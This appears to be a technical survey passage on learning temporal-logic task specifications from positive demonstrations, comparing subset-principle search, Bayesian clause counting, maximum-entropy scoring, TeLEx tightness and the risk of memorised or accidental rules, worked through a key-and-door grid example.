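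The size bound of ten may have been too small for some patterns. Two of the 12 have sizes of 17 and 19 as the paper writes them. Unless these two have much shorter equivalents, the learner could not have returned them, and there may have been no consistent formula of size ten that implied them.

The time limit is another likely cause. The implementations search for a formula of size one, then size two, and so on up to the bound. If time runs out during the search at size five, the learner has at best a most specific formula for a bound of four. Its current guess still fits all the demonstrations, but it may not be the most specific formula for the bound the user chose.

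The semi-symbolic algorithm also had a fixed horizon, a maximum length for the trace that has to separate the new formula from the current one. The horizon has to be 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹) steps to guarantee a correct result. For n = 10, that number has 617 digits, so Roy and colleagues set the horizon to eight. They acknowledge that the algorithm then no longer solves the problem exactly, but consider its formulas good enough in practice.

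A horizon of eight is shorter than the ten-step demonstrations. The formula "not in lava at step 9" has size ten when written with eight X operators. It is more specific than "true", but every trace of eight steps or fewer satisfies both, so the solver can't distinguish them. A short horizon can therefore make the learner stop too early, but it can't lead to a wrong replacement, because the learner still checks with full automata that each new formula implies the current one.

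The counterexample-guided algorithm had no such horizon but succeeded in only three cases, compared with five for the semi-symbolic algorithm. This suggests that the time limit hurt performance more than the horizon did.

### Two rules learned from drone flights

Roy and colleagues also tried the LTLf learners on 10,000 traces from a simulated drone. Each step recorded features such as whether the battery was low, whether the drone was gliding, and whether it was changing its yaw (the direction it points) or its roll (its sideways tilt). They sorted the traces into three clusters of similar flights and ran both learners on each cluster, again with a size bound of ten and a horizon of eight, but with an hour for each run. The semi-symbolic algorithm was 260.73% faster on average. The paper gives two of the learned formulas:

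- F glide → G glide: the drone either glides for the whole flight or never glides.
- G(yaw → roll): whenever the drone changes its yaw, it also changes its roll.

Both formulas are easy to read, and an engineer could learn something about the drone from them. However, there was no true formula to compare them with, and each may describe only one cluster.

Both formulas have size four, and neither can be a most specific formula of size ten or less if every recorded flight lasts at least two steps. Adding "∧ X(yaw → yaw)" to the second formula brings its size to seven and adds only the requirement that the flight have a second step. The longer formula still fits every recorded flight, but it rejects one-step flights that the shorter one allows. The same addition works for the first formula, with "glide" in place of "yaw". A horizon of eight is long enough to reveal this difference, so the searches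 probably ran out of time.

A complete search would have had to fill the rest of the size bound with any restrictions that happened to fit the flights, such as a minimum length. So the published formulas are probably more readable than the ones that would solve the problem as stated.

### Searching through chains instead of formulas

In 2020, Ehlers and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by restricting their learner to LTL ∩ ACTL, the properties that can be written both in LTL and in ACTL, a logic for requirements on all possible futures of a system. They report that this fragment contains the vast majority of specifications in published case studies. It excludes some LTL formulas, such as F G d over infinite traces, which means the robot eventually stays at the door forever.

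The method works with infinite traces, and the user writes each demonstration as a beginning followed by a part that repeats for ever, such as "e k e d" and then e without end. The automaton it returns has one chain of states for each way a trace can go wrong, and the key-and-door task needs three:

- Touching lava: the chain waits in its first state whatever the robot does, and lava leads to a rejecting state that it never leaves.
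- Reaching the door before the key: the chain waits while the robot meets only empty cells or lava, and the door leads to a permanent rejecting state.
- Never reaching the door: the chain has one rejecting state, where it stays until the robot reaches the door.

None of these chains has more than two states, so a limit of two states per chain is enough for the whole task, even though the task formula has size ten.

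With four symbols, there are fewer than 4,096 possible chains of length two to test against the demonstrations, but about 268 million of length four. Each step in a chain has a set of symbols that trigger it, and adding a symbol to that set can only make the chain reject more traces. In the lava chain, for example, only lava triggers the rejecting state. If the key triggered it too, the chain would reject all three demonstrations, and so would any chain made by adding more triggers to it. The learner can therefore skip most chains and look only for the strictest ones that reject no demonstration.

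The learner can compare two chains in this way just by comparing sets of symbols, without testing whether one whole language contains another. It also avoids a SAT problem that grows with every demonstration, which Ehlers and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to adapting Avellaneda and Petrenko's method to infinite traces. Finally, the learner merges the chains into a smaller automaton. The main drawback is limited expressive power, as Roy and colleagues point out that the method cannot be extended to all of LTL.

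### Counting traces instead of comparing languages

The most recent work on the automaton problem, Bordais and Neider's *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2026), replaces language inclusion with word counting. Bordais and Neider still describe Roy and colleagues' symbolic algorithm as the state of the art, but the best known upper bound on the number of rounds that algorithm needs is exponential in the number of states.

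Bordais and Neider score each automaton with at most n states by counting the traces of at most 2n − 2 steps that it accepts, and look for a consistent automaton with the lowest score. Such an automaton is always a most specific one. If it weren't, the language of some other consistent automaton with at most n states would be a strict subset of its language. Two automata of this size with different languages must differ on some trace of at most 2n − 2 steps. The other automaton would therefore reject at least one trace that the first accepts and accept none that the first rejects, so its score would be lower, which is impossible because the first has the lowest score.

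Because the score is a number, the learner can find the lowest one by binary search. At each step, the solver checks whether some consistent automaton has a score of at most k, and the result halves the range of possible scores. With ten states and four symbols, this takes at most 38 checks.

Each question can still be hard to answer. Bordais and Neider prove that deciding whether a consistent automaton with a score of at most k exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They describe this as the first complexity result directly related to learning automata from positive examples only. The result leaves open how hard the original problem is, because most specific automata need not have the lowest score, and finding any one of them might be easier.

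The new method gives the whole task to an optimisation program that minimises the score directly, instead of searching by halving. In experiments on the same 28 sets of traces that Roy and colleagues used, it was much slower than the symbolic algorithm. This was partly because the symbolic algorithm never reached its exponential worst case and needed at most about 20 rounds.

The score was more useful for choosing a starting point. Bordais and Neider wrote a quick search that generates random automata and improves them one transition at a time. They then started the symbolic algorithm from the best one instead of from the automaton that accepts everything. They tested this on the ten hardest cases, which had each taken the symbolic algorithm at least 500 seconds with only seven or eight states. The combination was significantly faster in three cases. In two more, the symbolic algorithm itself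 finished much sooner, but the time spent finding the starting point cancelled most of the gain. The other five showed no improvement.

Comparing LTLf formulas by counting the traces that satisfy them is hard when traces can have any length. Two formulas of size n may differ only on traces of length doubly exponential in n, so the learner would have to count traces up to that length. If the length is fixed at four, the learner can count directly, and with a size bound of three it would choose G ¬l for the key-and-door demonstrations. Even then, a low count makes a formula more likely to be the intended task only if the learner also makes assumptions about how probable different demonstrations are.

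For LTL, Neider and Roy's January 2025 survey lists only Roy and colleagues' method as guaranteeing a most specific formula. Other LTL learners have become much faster, notably one by Valizadeh and colleagues that runs on graphics processors, but they require negative examples. The counterexample-guided algorithm generates negative examples, so a faster learner could in principle replace the SAT solver in most rounds, but not in the last, which requires proof that no suitable formula is left within the bound. Valizadeh and colleagues' learner guarantees only that any formula it returns fits the examples, so its failure to find one would not prove that none exists.

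## How do learners score formulas so that weak ones lose?

To judge how probable a formula is from the number of traces it allows, a learner must assume something about how people choose their demonstrations. The simplest assumption is that they pick uniformly at random from all the traces that complete the task. Under this assumption, the fewer traces a formula allows, the higher the probability it gives each one.

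### The size principle

If a formula's language contains N traces, the probability of drawing m particular demonstrations from it is (1/N)ᵐ, or zero if any of them violates the formula. The three key-and-door demonstrations have probability (1/25)³ under the task formula and (1/256)³ under "true", so they are (256/25)³, or about 1,074, times as likely under the task formula. They are (175/25)³, or 343, times as likely under the task formula as under F d ("reach the door").

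Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios by the prior odds, which express how plausible each formula was before the demonstrations. A learner that initially considered "true" a thousand times more plausible than the task formula would consider them equally plausible after three demonstrations and favour the task formula after a fourth. The prior matters most when the learner can return any LTLf formula, because the memorising formula then has the smallest language and the highest likelihood.

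This preference for small hypotheses is the size principle. Joshua Tenenbaum tested it on people in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). Eight volunteers saw one or four numbers that satisfied a hidden rule, then rated how likely 30 other numbers were to satisfy it too. After seeing the single number 60, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted the multiples of ten and rejected almost everything else, although "multiples of five" and "even numbers" also fit.

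The size principle predicts this change. The numbers from 1 to 100 include 10 multiples of ten, 20 multiples of five and 50 even numbers. A single example therefore favours multiples of ten by only 2 to 1 over multiples of five and 5 to 1 over even numbers. Four examples raise these ratios to 2⁴ = 16 to 1 and 5⁴ = 625 to 1.

Tenenbaum compared three models of these ratings. The first weighted every hypothesis by the size principle and averaged their predictions, which explained 91% of the variation. The second weighted hypotheses only by whether they fit the examples, which explained 74%. The third used only the smallest hypothesis, much as under the subset principle, and explained 47%. It was too strict after a single example and when many hypotheses of similar size fit.

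A specification learner can average in the same way. Suppose the candidates are the eight combinations of the task's three clauses, all equally plausible at first. After the three demonstrations, the task formula has probability 70%, and the other seven share the rest. To judge a new run, a monitor can add up the probabilities of the formulas that allow it. This gives "k e e e", which never reaches the door, a 20% chance of being acceptable. The lava run "k l d e" gets 7%, and "e d k e", which reaches the door before the key, gets 6%.

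Random sampling also removes the obstacle that Gold's theorem describes, because a teacher who draws traces at random cannot withhold the ones that contain lava. If the task is "true", ten lava-free traces in a row have a probability of (81/256)¹⁰, or about 1 in 100,000, so seeing them is evidence against "true". *TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, cites a general result of this kind by Horning. He proved that, for grammars that assign a probability to each rule, a learner converges on the correct grammar with probability one if the examples follow those probabilities.

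### When demonstrators do not choose at random

Suppose a robot wanders at random for three runs, and a supervisor then reports that all three completed the task. The task had no influence on the traces, so each had a probability of 1/256 whatever the task is. The supervisor's verdicts are also certain under every consistent formula. The evidence for the task formula over "true" is therefore 1 to 1, even if the traces are the same as before. A learner that works from the logs of an existing system may be in this position, because nobody chose the runs to illustrate a rule.

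People seem to take some account of this difference. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that participants followed the size principle more often, though still not consistently, when the experiment made it explicit that the examples came from the category in question.

A learner can also mistake a demonstrator's habit for a rule. Of the 25 successful traces, 18 never spend two steps in a row at the key. If 30 random demonstrations all avoid this, they favour a rule against it by (25/18)³⁰, or about 19,000 to 1. This is reasonable for random draws, since 30 of them would almost certainly include a counterexample if there were no such rule. But a demonstrator who sees no point in waiting at the key would also avoid it every time, and the learner would become nearly certain of a rule that does not exist.

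The calculation also needs a finite language. When traces can have any length, most useful formulas allow infinitely many traces, and the learner needs an assumed probability for each length before it can compare formulas. Even with a fixed length, counting the traces that satisfy a formula can take a very long time.

### Counting clauses instead of traces

Shah and colleagues introduced a Bayesian learner in 2018 and later extended it to use negative examples as well. Its formulas are conjunctions of clauses from a fixed list, and it estimates how specific a formula is from the number of clauses alone, so it doesn't have to count traces.

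Shah and colleagues reason that the true probability of a demonstration depends on the environment and on the demonstrator's habits, which the learner does not know. A formula with n clauses has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole formula true. If all the combinations are equally likely, the formula allows 1/2ⁿ of all traces. A demonstration that satisfies it therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2ⁿ.

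The task formula has three clauses and "true" has none, so each demonstration favours the task formula by 8 to 1, and three together favour it by 512 to 1. The table compares these odds with the exact odds from the size principle.

| Alternative formula | Odds for the task formula, counting traces | Odds for the task formula, counting clauses |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1,074 to 1 | 512 to 1 |
| F d | 343 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
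| ¬d U k | 111 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| G ¬l | 34 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| F d ∧ G ¬l | 18 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| F d ∧ (¬d U k) | 11 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| G ¬l ∧ (¬d U k) | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

Both methods rank the task formula first, and if all eight combinations start out equally plausible, both give it a probability of about 70%. They differ on individual clauses because the clauses do not each hold in half of all traces. F d holds in 68% and G ¬l in only 32%, so counting clauses gives too much credit for "reach the door" and too little for "never touch lava".

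Clauses can also overlap. Adding the redundant clause F k to the task formula excludes no traces, but it doubles the likelihood of each demonstration, so after three demonstrations the learner prefers the longer formula by 8 to 1. Redundant orderings have the same effect. When a task requires visiting four places in a fixed sequence, Shah and colleagues count all six pairwise orderings, although three of them imply the rest.

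A demonstration that violates a formula gives it a very low likelihood rather than eliminating it. Shah and colleagues chose this value intending one violation to cancel the support of four demonstrations that satisfy the formula. The learner can therefore keep a rule that a few demonstrators broke, which can help when they broke it by mistake.

A negative example favours the weaker formula when both formulas correctly reject it. Seven of the eight combinations of truth values violate the task formula, but only one of two violates F d, so a trace such as "l e e e", which both reject, favours F d by 1.75 to 1. This effect is small compared with that of a successful demonstration, which favours the task formula over F d by 4 to 1.

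### Does rewarding specificity help?

Shah and colleagues tested their learner with a simulated agent that moves around a plane, visiting points of interest and avoiding threats. The threats change position between demonstrations. If a threat covers a point of interest, the agent does not have to visit that point. The learner is given the possible clauses and has to infer which ones the task contains.

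In the first scenario, the agent had to avoid five threats and visit four points in a fixed order. Shah and colleagues compared the clause-counting likelihood with one that ignores specificity, giving every formula the same value for a demonstration that satisfies it. Clause counting was better at recovering the complete specification. Without it, the learner gave more probability to formulas that fit every demonstration and had high prior probability, and these tended to be simple and uninformative.

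The prior did not prevent this, even though it includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. More demonstrations did not help much either. As their number grew, the clause-counting learner concentrated on fewer formulas, but the other learner did not. In the key-and-door task, all eight combinations fit the three demonstrations, so a learner that ignores specificity does not change their relative probabilities, even after further successful demonstrations.

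The prior on orderings also affected the results. The chain prior arranges the points in separate chains, each with a fixed order. The tree prior arranges them in branching trees and tends to produce longer sequences. In the first scenario, the tree prior came closer to the true specification with few demonstrations but had not recovered it exactly after 30. The chain prior recovered the exact specification with enough demonstrations.

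In the second scenario, the agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order and could visit points 2 and 4 at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the learner's five most probable formulas under both priors. The third scenario had five points and no required order, and ten demonstrations were enough to make the true formula the most probable one under both priors.

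Ten demonstrations are probably enough in the third scenario because an accidental ordering is unlikely to hold in all of them. If the agent visits the points in random order, "point 1 before point 2" holds in all ten demonstrations with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Counting a factor of 2 for each clause is also about right here, since a random order satisfies the clause half the time.

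Shah and colleagues measure the similarity of two formulas by dividing the number of clauses they share by the number that appear in either. They report more than 90% similarity between the learned and true specifications, both in these simulations and when people set a dinner table. The measure doesn't account for what the clauses exclude. In the key-and-door task, leaving out the lava clause gives a similarity of 2/3, and adding the mistaken rule about waiting at the key gives 3/4. The scores are close, but the formula without the lava clause allows 30 runs through lava, while the one with the mistaken rule allows no violations.

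The learner explores formulas by a random walk that visits more probable ones more often. Drawing 10,000 samples took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, a method by Kong and colleagues that tries all shorter formulas before longer ones. It finished in 33 minutes with up to three clauses but found none of the intended behaviour. It did not finish within 24 hours with five or ten clauses.

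The learner's uncertainty can also guide its questions. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain and asks a teacher to judge it. Under the size principle's probabilities for the key-and-door task, that would be a run such as "k e e e", which has a 20% chance of being acceptable. In simulations, this method came at least as close to the intended specification as demonstrations alone. When people used it to teach a robot to set a table, the learned specification's average similarity to the intended one was 0.86.

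### Comparing the demonstrator with a random agent

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measure specificity differently, by the probability that an agent choosing its actions at random would satisfy the formula. If a random agent would usually succeed, the demonstrator's success is weak evidence of its aims. The 2018 version of their paper derives a score from this idea using the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond the known facts.

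Let s be the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy a formula, and r the probability that the random agent satisfies it. The derivation goes like this:

1. The known facts are how the environment responds to actions and that the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability s. Nothing is known about which satisfying traces the demonstrator prefers.
2. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore starts from the random agent's probabilities. It multiplies the probability of every satisfying trace by s/r and of every violating trace by (1 − s)/(1 − r), which makes the two groups add up to s and 1 − s.
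3. Of m demonstrations, sm satisfy the formula and (1 − s)m violate it. Their joint probability is the random agent's probability of producing them, multiplied by (s/r)^(sm) × ((1 − s)/(1 − r))^((1 − s)m).
4. The random agent's probability of producing the demonstrations is the same for every formula, so it cannot affect the comparison. Taking the logarithm of the rest and dividing by m gives the score:

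s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))

For a perfect demonstrator, s = 1 and the score is just ln(1/r). If a random agent produces each of the 256 key-and-door traces equally often, "true" scores 0, F d scores 0.38 and the task formula scores 2.33. With three demonstrations, the odds for the task formula over "true" are e^(3 × 2.33), the same 1,074 to 1 as before. The size principle is therefore a special case of this score, in which the demonstrator is perfect and the random agent produces all traces equally often.

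Without a correction, the score would also reward formulas that the demonstrator satisfies less often than the random agent. No demonstration touches lava, whereas 68% of random runs do, so "touch lava" would score 1.15, the same as "never touch lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator satisfies the intended formula at least as often as the random agent does, and they give a score of zero to any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often.

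The score depends on the environment, unlike a count of traces. Suppose the random robot finds an empty cell at 70% of steps and the key, the door and lava at 10% each. It then reaches the door in 34% of runs and avoids lava in 66%. The score of F d rises from 0.38 to 1.07 because the door is now harder to find, and the score of G ¬l falls from 1.15 to 0.42 because lava is easier to avoid. The task formula still scores far higher, at 3.26.

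The score can also rank formulas when neither is more specific than the other, though the highest-scoring formula may be a bad choice. With a size bound of three, eight most specific formulas fit the demonstrations. If all traces are equally likely, G ¬l scores highest, and it is a real part of the task. In the mostly empty environment, k ∨ X k ("be at the key at step 1 or 2") scores highest. A random robot rarely gets to the key that early, so the formula scores well, as if the demonstrator had intended the timing.

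### The subset principle as a theorem

For nested formulas, the score always agrees with the subset principle. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if each formula in a sequence implies the next, and all of them fit exactly the same demonstrations, none scores higher than the most specific one. They all have the same s because they fit the same demonstrations. A more specific formula cannot be easier for the random agent to satisfy, so its r is no higher, and for a given s the score does not rise as r increases. For example, the score falls from 2.33 for the task formula to 1.37 for F d ∧ G ¬l, 0.38 for F d and 0 for "true".

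The theorem also saves a lot of computation. Checking whether the demonstrations satisfy a formula is quick, but calculating r exactly is #P-complete, which means that no fast algorithm is known for it. The learner therefore starts from "false" and works towards more general formulas. It calculates r for a formula only if that formula fits more demonstrations than each of its nearest more specific neighbours. Otherwise, one of those neighbours fits the same number and scores at least as well.

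Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried this in a grid world with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. The learner started with the rules that the robot must recharge and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach an additional rule, that after stepping in water the robot must visit a drying tile before recharging. The learner had 930 candidate formulas, each combining the known rules with one possible extra rule.

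The learner found exactly the intended rule. It calculated r for 172 candidates, about 18% of the total, and took about 95 seconds. But the test covered only one task, the list of candidates contained the right answer, and the learner had prior information about lava. The result doesn't show how well the score would work if the learner had to discover the whole task.

### Mistakes, wind and detours

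A demonstration that violates a formula lowers the formula's score but does not eliminate it. Suppose someone adds the accidental lava run "k l d e" to the three key-and-door demonstrations. The task formula now fits three of the four and scores 1.21, while the formula without the lava clause fits all four and scores 1.54. After three more correct demonstrations, the task formula fits six of seven and scores 1.60, so it is ahead again.

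Sometimes a violation is not the demonstrator's fault. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes an agent that wind blows off course as it tries to reach a yellow tile without touching red ones. An observer can see what the agent was trying to do even though it failed. The 2018 score cannot handle such cases properly, because its distribution allows an agent's choices to depend on chance events that have not happened yet. The score is accurate only if the environment is deterministic or the agent fixes all its actions in advance.

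Their replacement allows each action to depend only on what has already happened, and assumes the agent is more likely to choose actions with a better chance of success. A direct calculation would have to consider every possible history, and the number of these grows exponentially with the length of a run. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge histories whose differences do not affect the rest of the task, using a compact diagram whose size grows at most linearly with the length.

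A learner that models how the demonstrator plans can also use a detour as evidence about the task. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that slips into water and then visits a drying tile, although a shorter path leads directly to the recharging tile. This choice would be surprising if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, but it makes sense if the agent has to dry off before recharging.

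The DISS method starts with a candidate task and uses a planner to calculate how surprising the demonstrations would be if that were the task. It then looks for a run whose label, if changed, would make them less surprising. In the example, labelling the direct path as a failure would help explain the detour. DISS adds the relabelled run to a list and uses another program to find a small automaton that agrees with the list, which becomes the next candidate. Preferring small automata keeps the explanation simple, and the surprise calculation penalises tasks that don't explain the demonstrator's choices.

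DISS can identify a task from only one or two demonstrations, but it assumes that the demonstrator plans sensibly. If the agent in the example visited the drying tile out of curiosity, DISS could learn a rule that does not exist.

### Formulas with numerical thresholds

Many specifications for physical systems involve measurements such as speed or temperature. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to conditions on these measurements, such as "the speed is always above 0". A user can supply a template with an unknown threshold for the learner to find.

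The standard score for an STL formula is its robustness, roughly the margin by which a trace satisfies it. Robustness suits a controller that should stay well away from danger, but it is the wrong score for a learner with only positive examples. As Jha and colleagues point out, a measurement that is always above 0 is also above −100 by a much larger margin, so maximising robustness favours the weaker formula.

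Suppose a car begins to turn and its speed falls to 8 within six seconds. The template is "within six seconds of starting to turn, the speed falls to α or below". For this trace, the robustness is r = α − 8. The most specific threshold, 8, has a robustness of 0. A threshold of 1,000 has a robustness of 992, but the user learns nothing about the car from it.

Minimising the absolute value of r would favour 8, but it has two disadvantages. A threshold of 7.99 looks almost perfect, even though the trace violates it. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at zero, which causes problems for optimisation methods that follow the slope of a function. TeLEx, the learner that Jha and colleagues published in 2017, uses a smooth "tightness" score instead:

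1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The user chooses β, which must be at least 1. The table gives the scores for β = 10.

| Threshold α | Margin r | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −2.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.001 |

If the trace violates the formula, r is negative and the second term makes the score negative. If the threshold is far too loose, both terms are close to zero. The score is highest at a threshold of about 8.24, just above the boundary. Raising β to 20 moves the best threshold to about 8.15, but very large values of β make the calculation numerically unstable. Because the score is smooth, TeLEx can follow its slope, which Jha and colleagues report is 30 to 100 times faster than the best methods that do not use slopes.

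When a formula has one threshold, α, TeLEx applies the subset principle with a small tolerance. The formulas are nested, and lowering α makes them more specific. TeLEx searches for the lowest α that fits the runs. But a single unusual run can determine the result. If one car slows only to 13, α has to be at least 13 for every car.

Formulas with several thresholds are harder to score. Jha and colleagues call a formula tight if every trace satisfies it and some small change to its thresholds would make at least one trace violate it. Suppose the template is "the speed always stays between a and b", and the recorded speeds range from 8 to 15. The formula with a = −1,000 and b = 15 counts as tight because slightly lowering b excludes a recorded trace, even though its lower limit is useless.

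The 2017 version of *TeLEx* relied on the user to choose a suitable template, which can rule out trivial formulas. In a longer version, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) added a way to learn the formula's structure by building more complex formulas step by step, guided by the robustness of their parts.

### Newer methods and language models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 rely less on a formula's specificity and more on information about failures. Roy and Huang ask a teacher to label new traces. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* relies on labelled failures to rule out weak formulas, since its optimisation method searches for short formulas.

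*LATMOS* (2025) starts with only positive demonstrations and alters them to create negative ones. It trains a neural network to represent the task as a kind of continuous automaton, which can check a robot's plan or generate one. The result depends on which alterations are labelled as failures. In the key-and-door task, swapping the middle steps of "e k d e" gives "e d k e", which is a real violation. But swapping the first two steps of "e k e d" gives "k e e d", which completes the task, so labelling it as a failure would teach the learner a false rule. The trained network also doesn't provide a formula that a person can read or compare with another.

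Ordinary language can provide some of the missing information. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) translates written instructions into temporal logic rather than inferring the task from demonstrations. The two approaches could be combined by having a language model supply the Bayesian prior, an estimate of how plausible each formula is before the learner sees any demonstrations.

Such a prior could help most with rules that the demonstrations support for the wrong reasons. The three key-and-door demonstrations contain neither lava nor two steps in a row at the key, and a language model would probably rate a ban on lava as much more plausible than a ban on waiting at the key. If it put the odds against the ban on waiting at 100 to 1, the learner would need 15 demonstrations without waiting before it preferred that ban, because under random sampling each one favours it by only 25 to 18. By then, the learner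 would very probably have seen a run that breaks the ban.

The model could also be wrong. If it assigned odds of 100 to 1 against the lava clause, perhaps by misinterpreting "lava" as the name of a harmless floor colour, six lava-free demonstrations would be enough to correct the error. Six are enough because a ban on lava excludes more than half of the runs that would otherwise be acceptable. A correct rule that excludes only a few runs would need many more demonstrations to overcome the same prior.

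## What goes wrong when the most specific formula memorises the demonstrations, and what prevents it?

If a learner can return any LTLf formula and scores formulas only by how few traces they allow, the memorising formula always scores highest. For the three key-and-door demonstrations, the size principle favours it over the task formula by (25/3)³, or about 579 to 1. Its maximum-entropy score is ln(256/3) = 4.45, compared with 2.33 for the task formula.

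Adding demonstrations corrects this only slowly. After m different demonstrations, the odds in favour of the memorising formula are (25/m)ᵐ, which rise to about 9,800 to 1 at nine demonstrations and return to even only at 25, when the two formulas allow the same traces. If traces can have any length, the task allows infinitely many, so the memorising formula never allows them all.

As a reward, the memorising formula gives 1 to the three demonstrated runs and 0 to everything else, including the other 22 runs that complete the task. This may do little harm in the original layout, because a robot that copies a demonstration reaches the door safely. In all three demonstrations, though, the robot is at the key by step 2. If the layout changes and the robot starts too far away to get there before step 3, the only run that completes the task is "e e k d", which gets a reward of 0, like every other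 possible run. That is as useless for training as the reward of 1 that "true" gives to every run. A synthesis algorithm would correctly report that no controller can satisfy the formula. A monitor would raise a false alarm on 88% of successful runs if all 25 were equally common.

An engineer would probably notice complete memorisation, since the formula has size 20 and reads like a log of the demonstrations. Partial memorisation, where the learner returns the right formula plus a rule or two that describe the demonstrators' habits, is harder to notice.

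### An accidental rule at the dinner table

Shah and colleagues found a rule of this kind in their dinner-table task. Six people gave the 71 demonstrations, and the pieces they needed depended on the food. The real task required only the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the tree prior, the learner also required the fork before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke that rule.

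A meal that needs all eight pieces can be set in 8! = 40,320 orders. The real task allows a sixth of these, or 6,720, and the extra rule halves that to 3,360. If people chose among the permitted orders at random, half of these demonstrations would break the rule. The small number of violations suggests that people follow the rule out of habit, although part of the imbalance arises because any demonstration that needs no fork, or no spoon, satisfies the rule automatically.

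Shah and colleagues do not explain why the fork rule survived despite four known exceptions, but their likelihood function may explain it. Each demonstration that satisfies the extra clause doubles the rule's relative likelihood. If each violation cancels four of these doublings, the rule still ends up 67 − 4 × 4 = 51 doublings ahead. But the chain prior can express the same rule, and with that prior the true formula was always among the five most probable. That would be odd if the demonstrations favoured the fork rule so strongly.

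The description of the penalty could also mean that each violation cancels the support that four demonstrations give to the whole formula. The true formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the pairwise orderings), so it would get 71 × 12 = 852 doublings. Adding the fork rule makes 13 clauses. The 67 satisfying demonstrations would then give 871 doublings and the four violations would remove 4 × 4 × 13 = 208, leaving 663. On this reading, the true formula should have easily beaten the version with the fork rule, and most likely the random walk, which drew only 10,000 samples, never reached it.

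A strict elimination learner would delete the fork rule only when a demonstration violated it. If each demonstration independently satisfies the rule with probability 67/71, the rule survives m demonstrations with probability (67/71)ᵐ, which is about 56% for 10 demonstrations, 31% for 20 and 5.5% for 50.

Fifty demonstrations may be enough to eliminate one rule that only reflects a habit, but a long formula can contain many such rules. If there were ten, each followed as often as the fork rule and independent of the others, there would be a 43% chance that at least one went unbroken in all 50 demonstrations. Real demonstrations also aren't independent of one another. If all four exceptions to the fork rule came from the same person, a learner that saw only the other five people would keep the rule, however many times those five set the table.

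One accidental clause can do only limited harm, because the learner soon deletes a clause that successful runs often break, and a clause they rarely break rejects few of them. If a fraction q of successful runs break the clause, the expected fraction that it wrongly rejects after m demonstrations is q(1 − q)ᵐ. For m = 50 this is never more than about 0.7%. Fifty such clauses could still wrongly reject up to 36% of successful runs in expectation. The calculation also assumes that future runs come from the same source as the demonstrations, but a robot may often have to break a rule that people almost never break by choice, for example because someone hands it the spoon first.

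Shah and colleagues classify the fork rule as an "extra" ordering, one that over-constrains the task without causing incorrect behaviour. That classification is fair if a robot uses the formula to set a table, but a monitor using the same rule would have rejected four of the 71 acceptable demonstrations.

### Why labelled failures do not remove accidental rules

Negative examples help a learner reject weak formulas, but they can't show that a clause is unnecessary. If a formula correctly rejects a failed run, then so does the same formula with an extra clause. Only a successful run that violates the extra clause can rule it out.

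The effect appears in the combat flying exercises, where Shah and colleagues simulated 24 missions and an expert labelled each of three objectives as achieved or failed. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula included that limit, but it also added requirements that were not part of the objective. The strike aircraft had to reach their target phase and release their weapons, and the friendly side had to shoot down 75% of the enemy. Shah and colleagues attribute the extra clauses to how often these events accompanied success. For the objective of destroying a ground target, the formula required the friendly side to shoot down every enemy aircraft, a requirement they also consider unnecessary.

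The choice of prior made little difference to how well the learner judged new missions. For the ground-target objective, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was 0.712 with the chain prior and 0.676 with the tree prior. Shah and colleagues suggest that the tree prior's preference for long sequences may have made the learner reject more successful missions. But there were only 24 missions, so the difference could easily be chance, and the learner scored the same with both priors on the other two objectives.

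### Limiting what the learner can return

The simplest way to prevent memorisation is to leave the memorising formula out of the candidates. The score that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use would select such a formula if it were available. But the 930 candidates in their experiment came from a small grammar with operators for "at every step so far", "at some step so far" and "since". It has no operator for "at the previous step" and allows little nesting, so no candidate could describe a run step by step. Fixed lists of clauses have the same effect. With either method, the designer has to know in advance what kinds of rule the task might contain.

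A size bound requires less knowledge. Roy and colleagues use one to stop the learner from overfitting the demonstrations and to keep the formula short enough to read. But the bound has to be close to the right size, because if it is too large, the learner adds further restrictions.

The key-and-door formula has size ten, and with three demonstrations a bound of 12 is already too loose. The robot isn't at the door at step 2 in any of them, so the learner can add "∧ X ¬d", which takes two more subformulas. The longer formula fits the bound and is more specific, so the task formula is no longer an acceptable answer. The addition excludes nine of the 25 successful traces, those in which the robot does the task fastest by going straight from the key to the door in the first two steps. A demonstration such as "k d e e" would rule out this restriction, but the learner might then add a different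 one.

### Charging for length

A learner can penalise a formula's length instead of capping it, so that a longer formula is chosen only if it fits the demonstrations sufficiently more closely. Learners usually measure both length and fit in bits. They add the bits needed to write down the formula to the bits needed to pick out the demonstrations from the formula's language, and choose the formula with the smallest total. This is the principle of minimum description length, and it amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior that halves a formula's probability for every extra bit of length.

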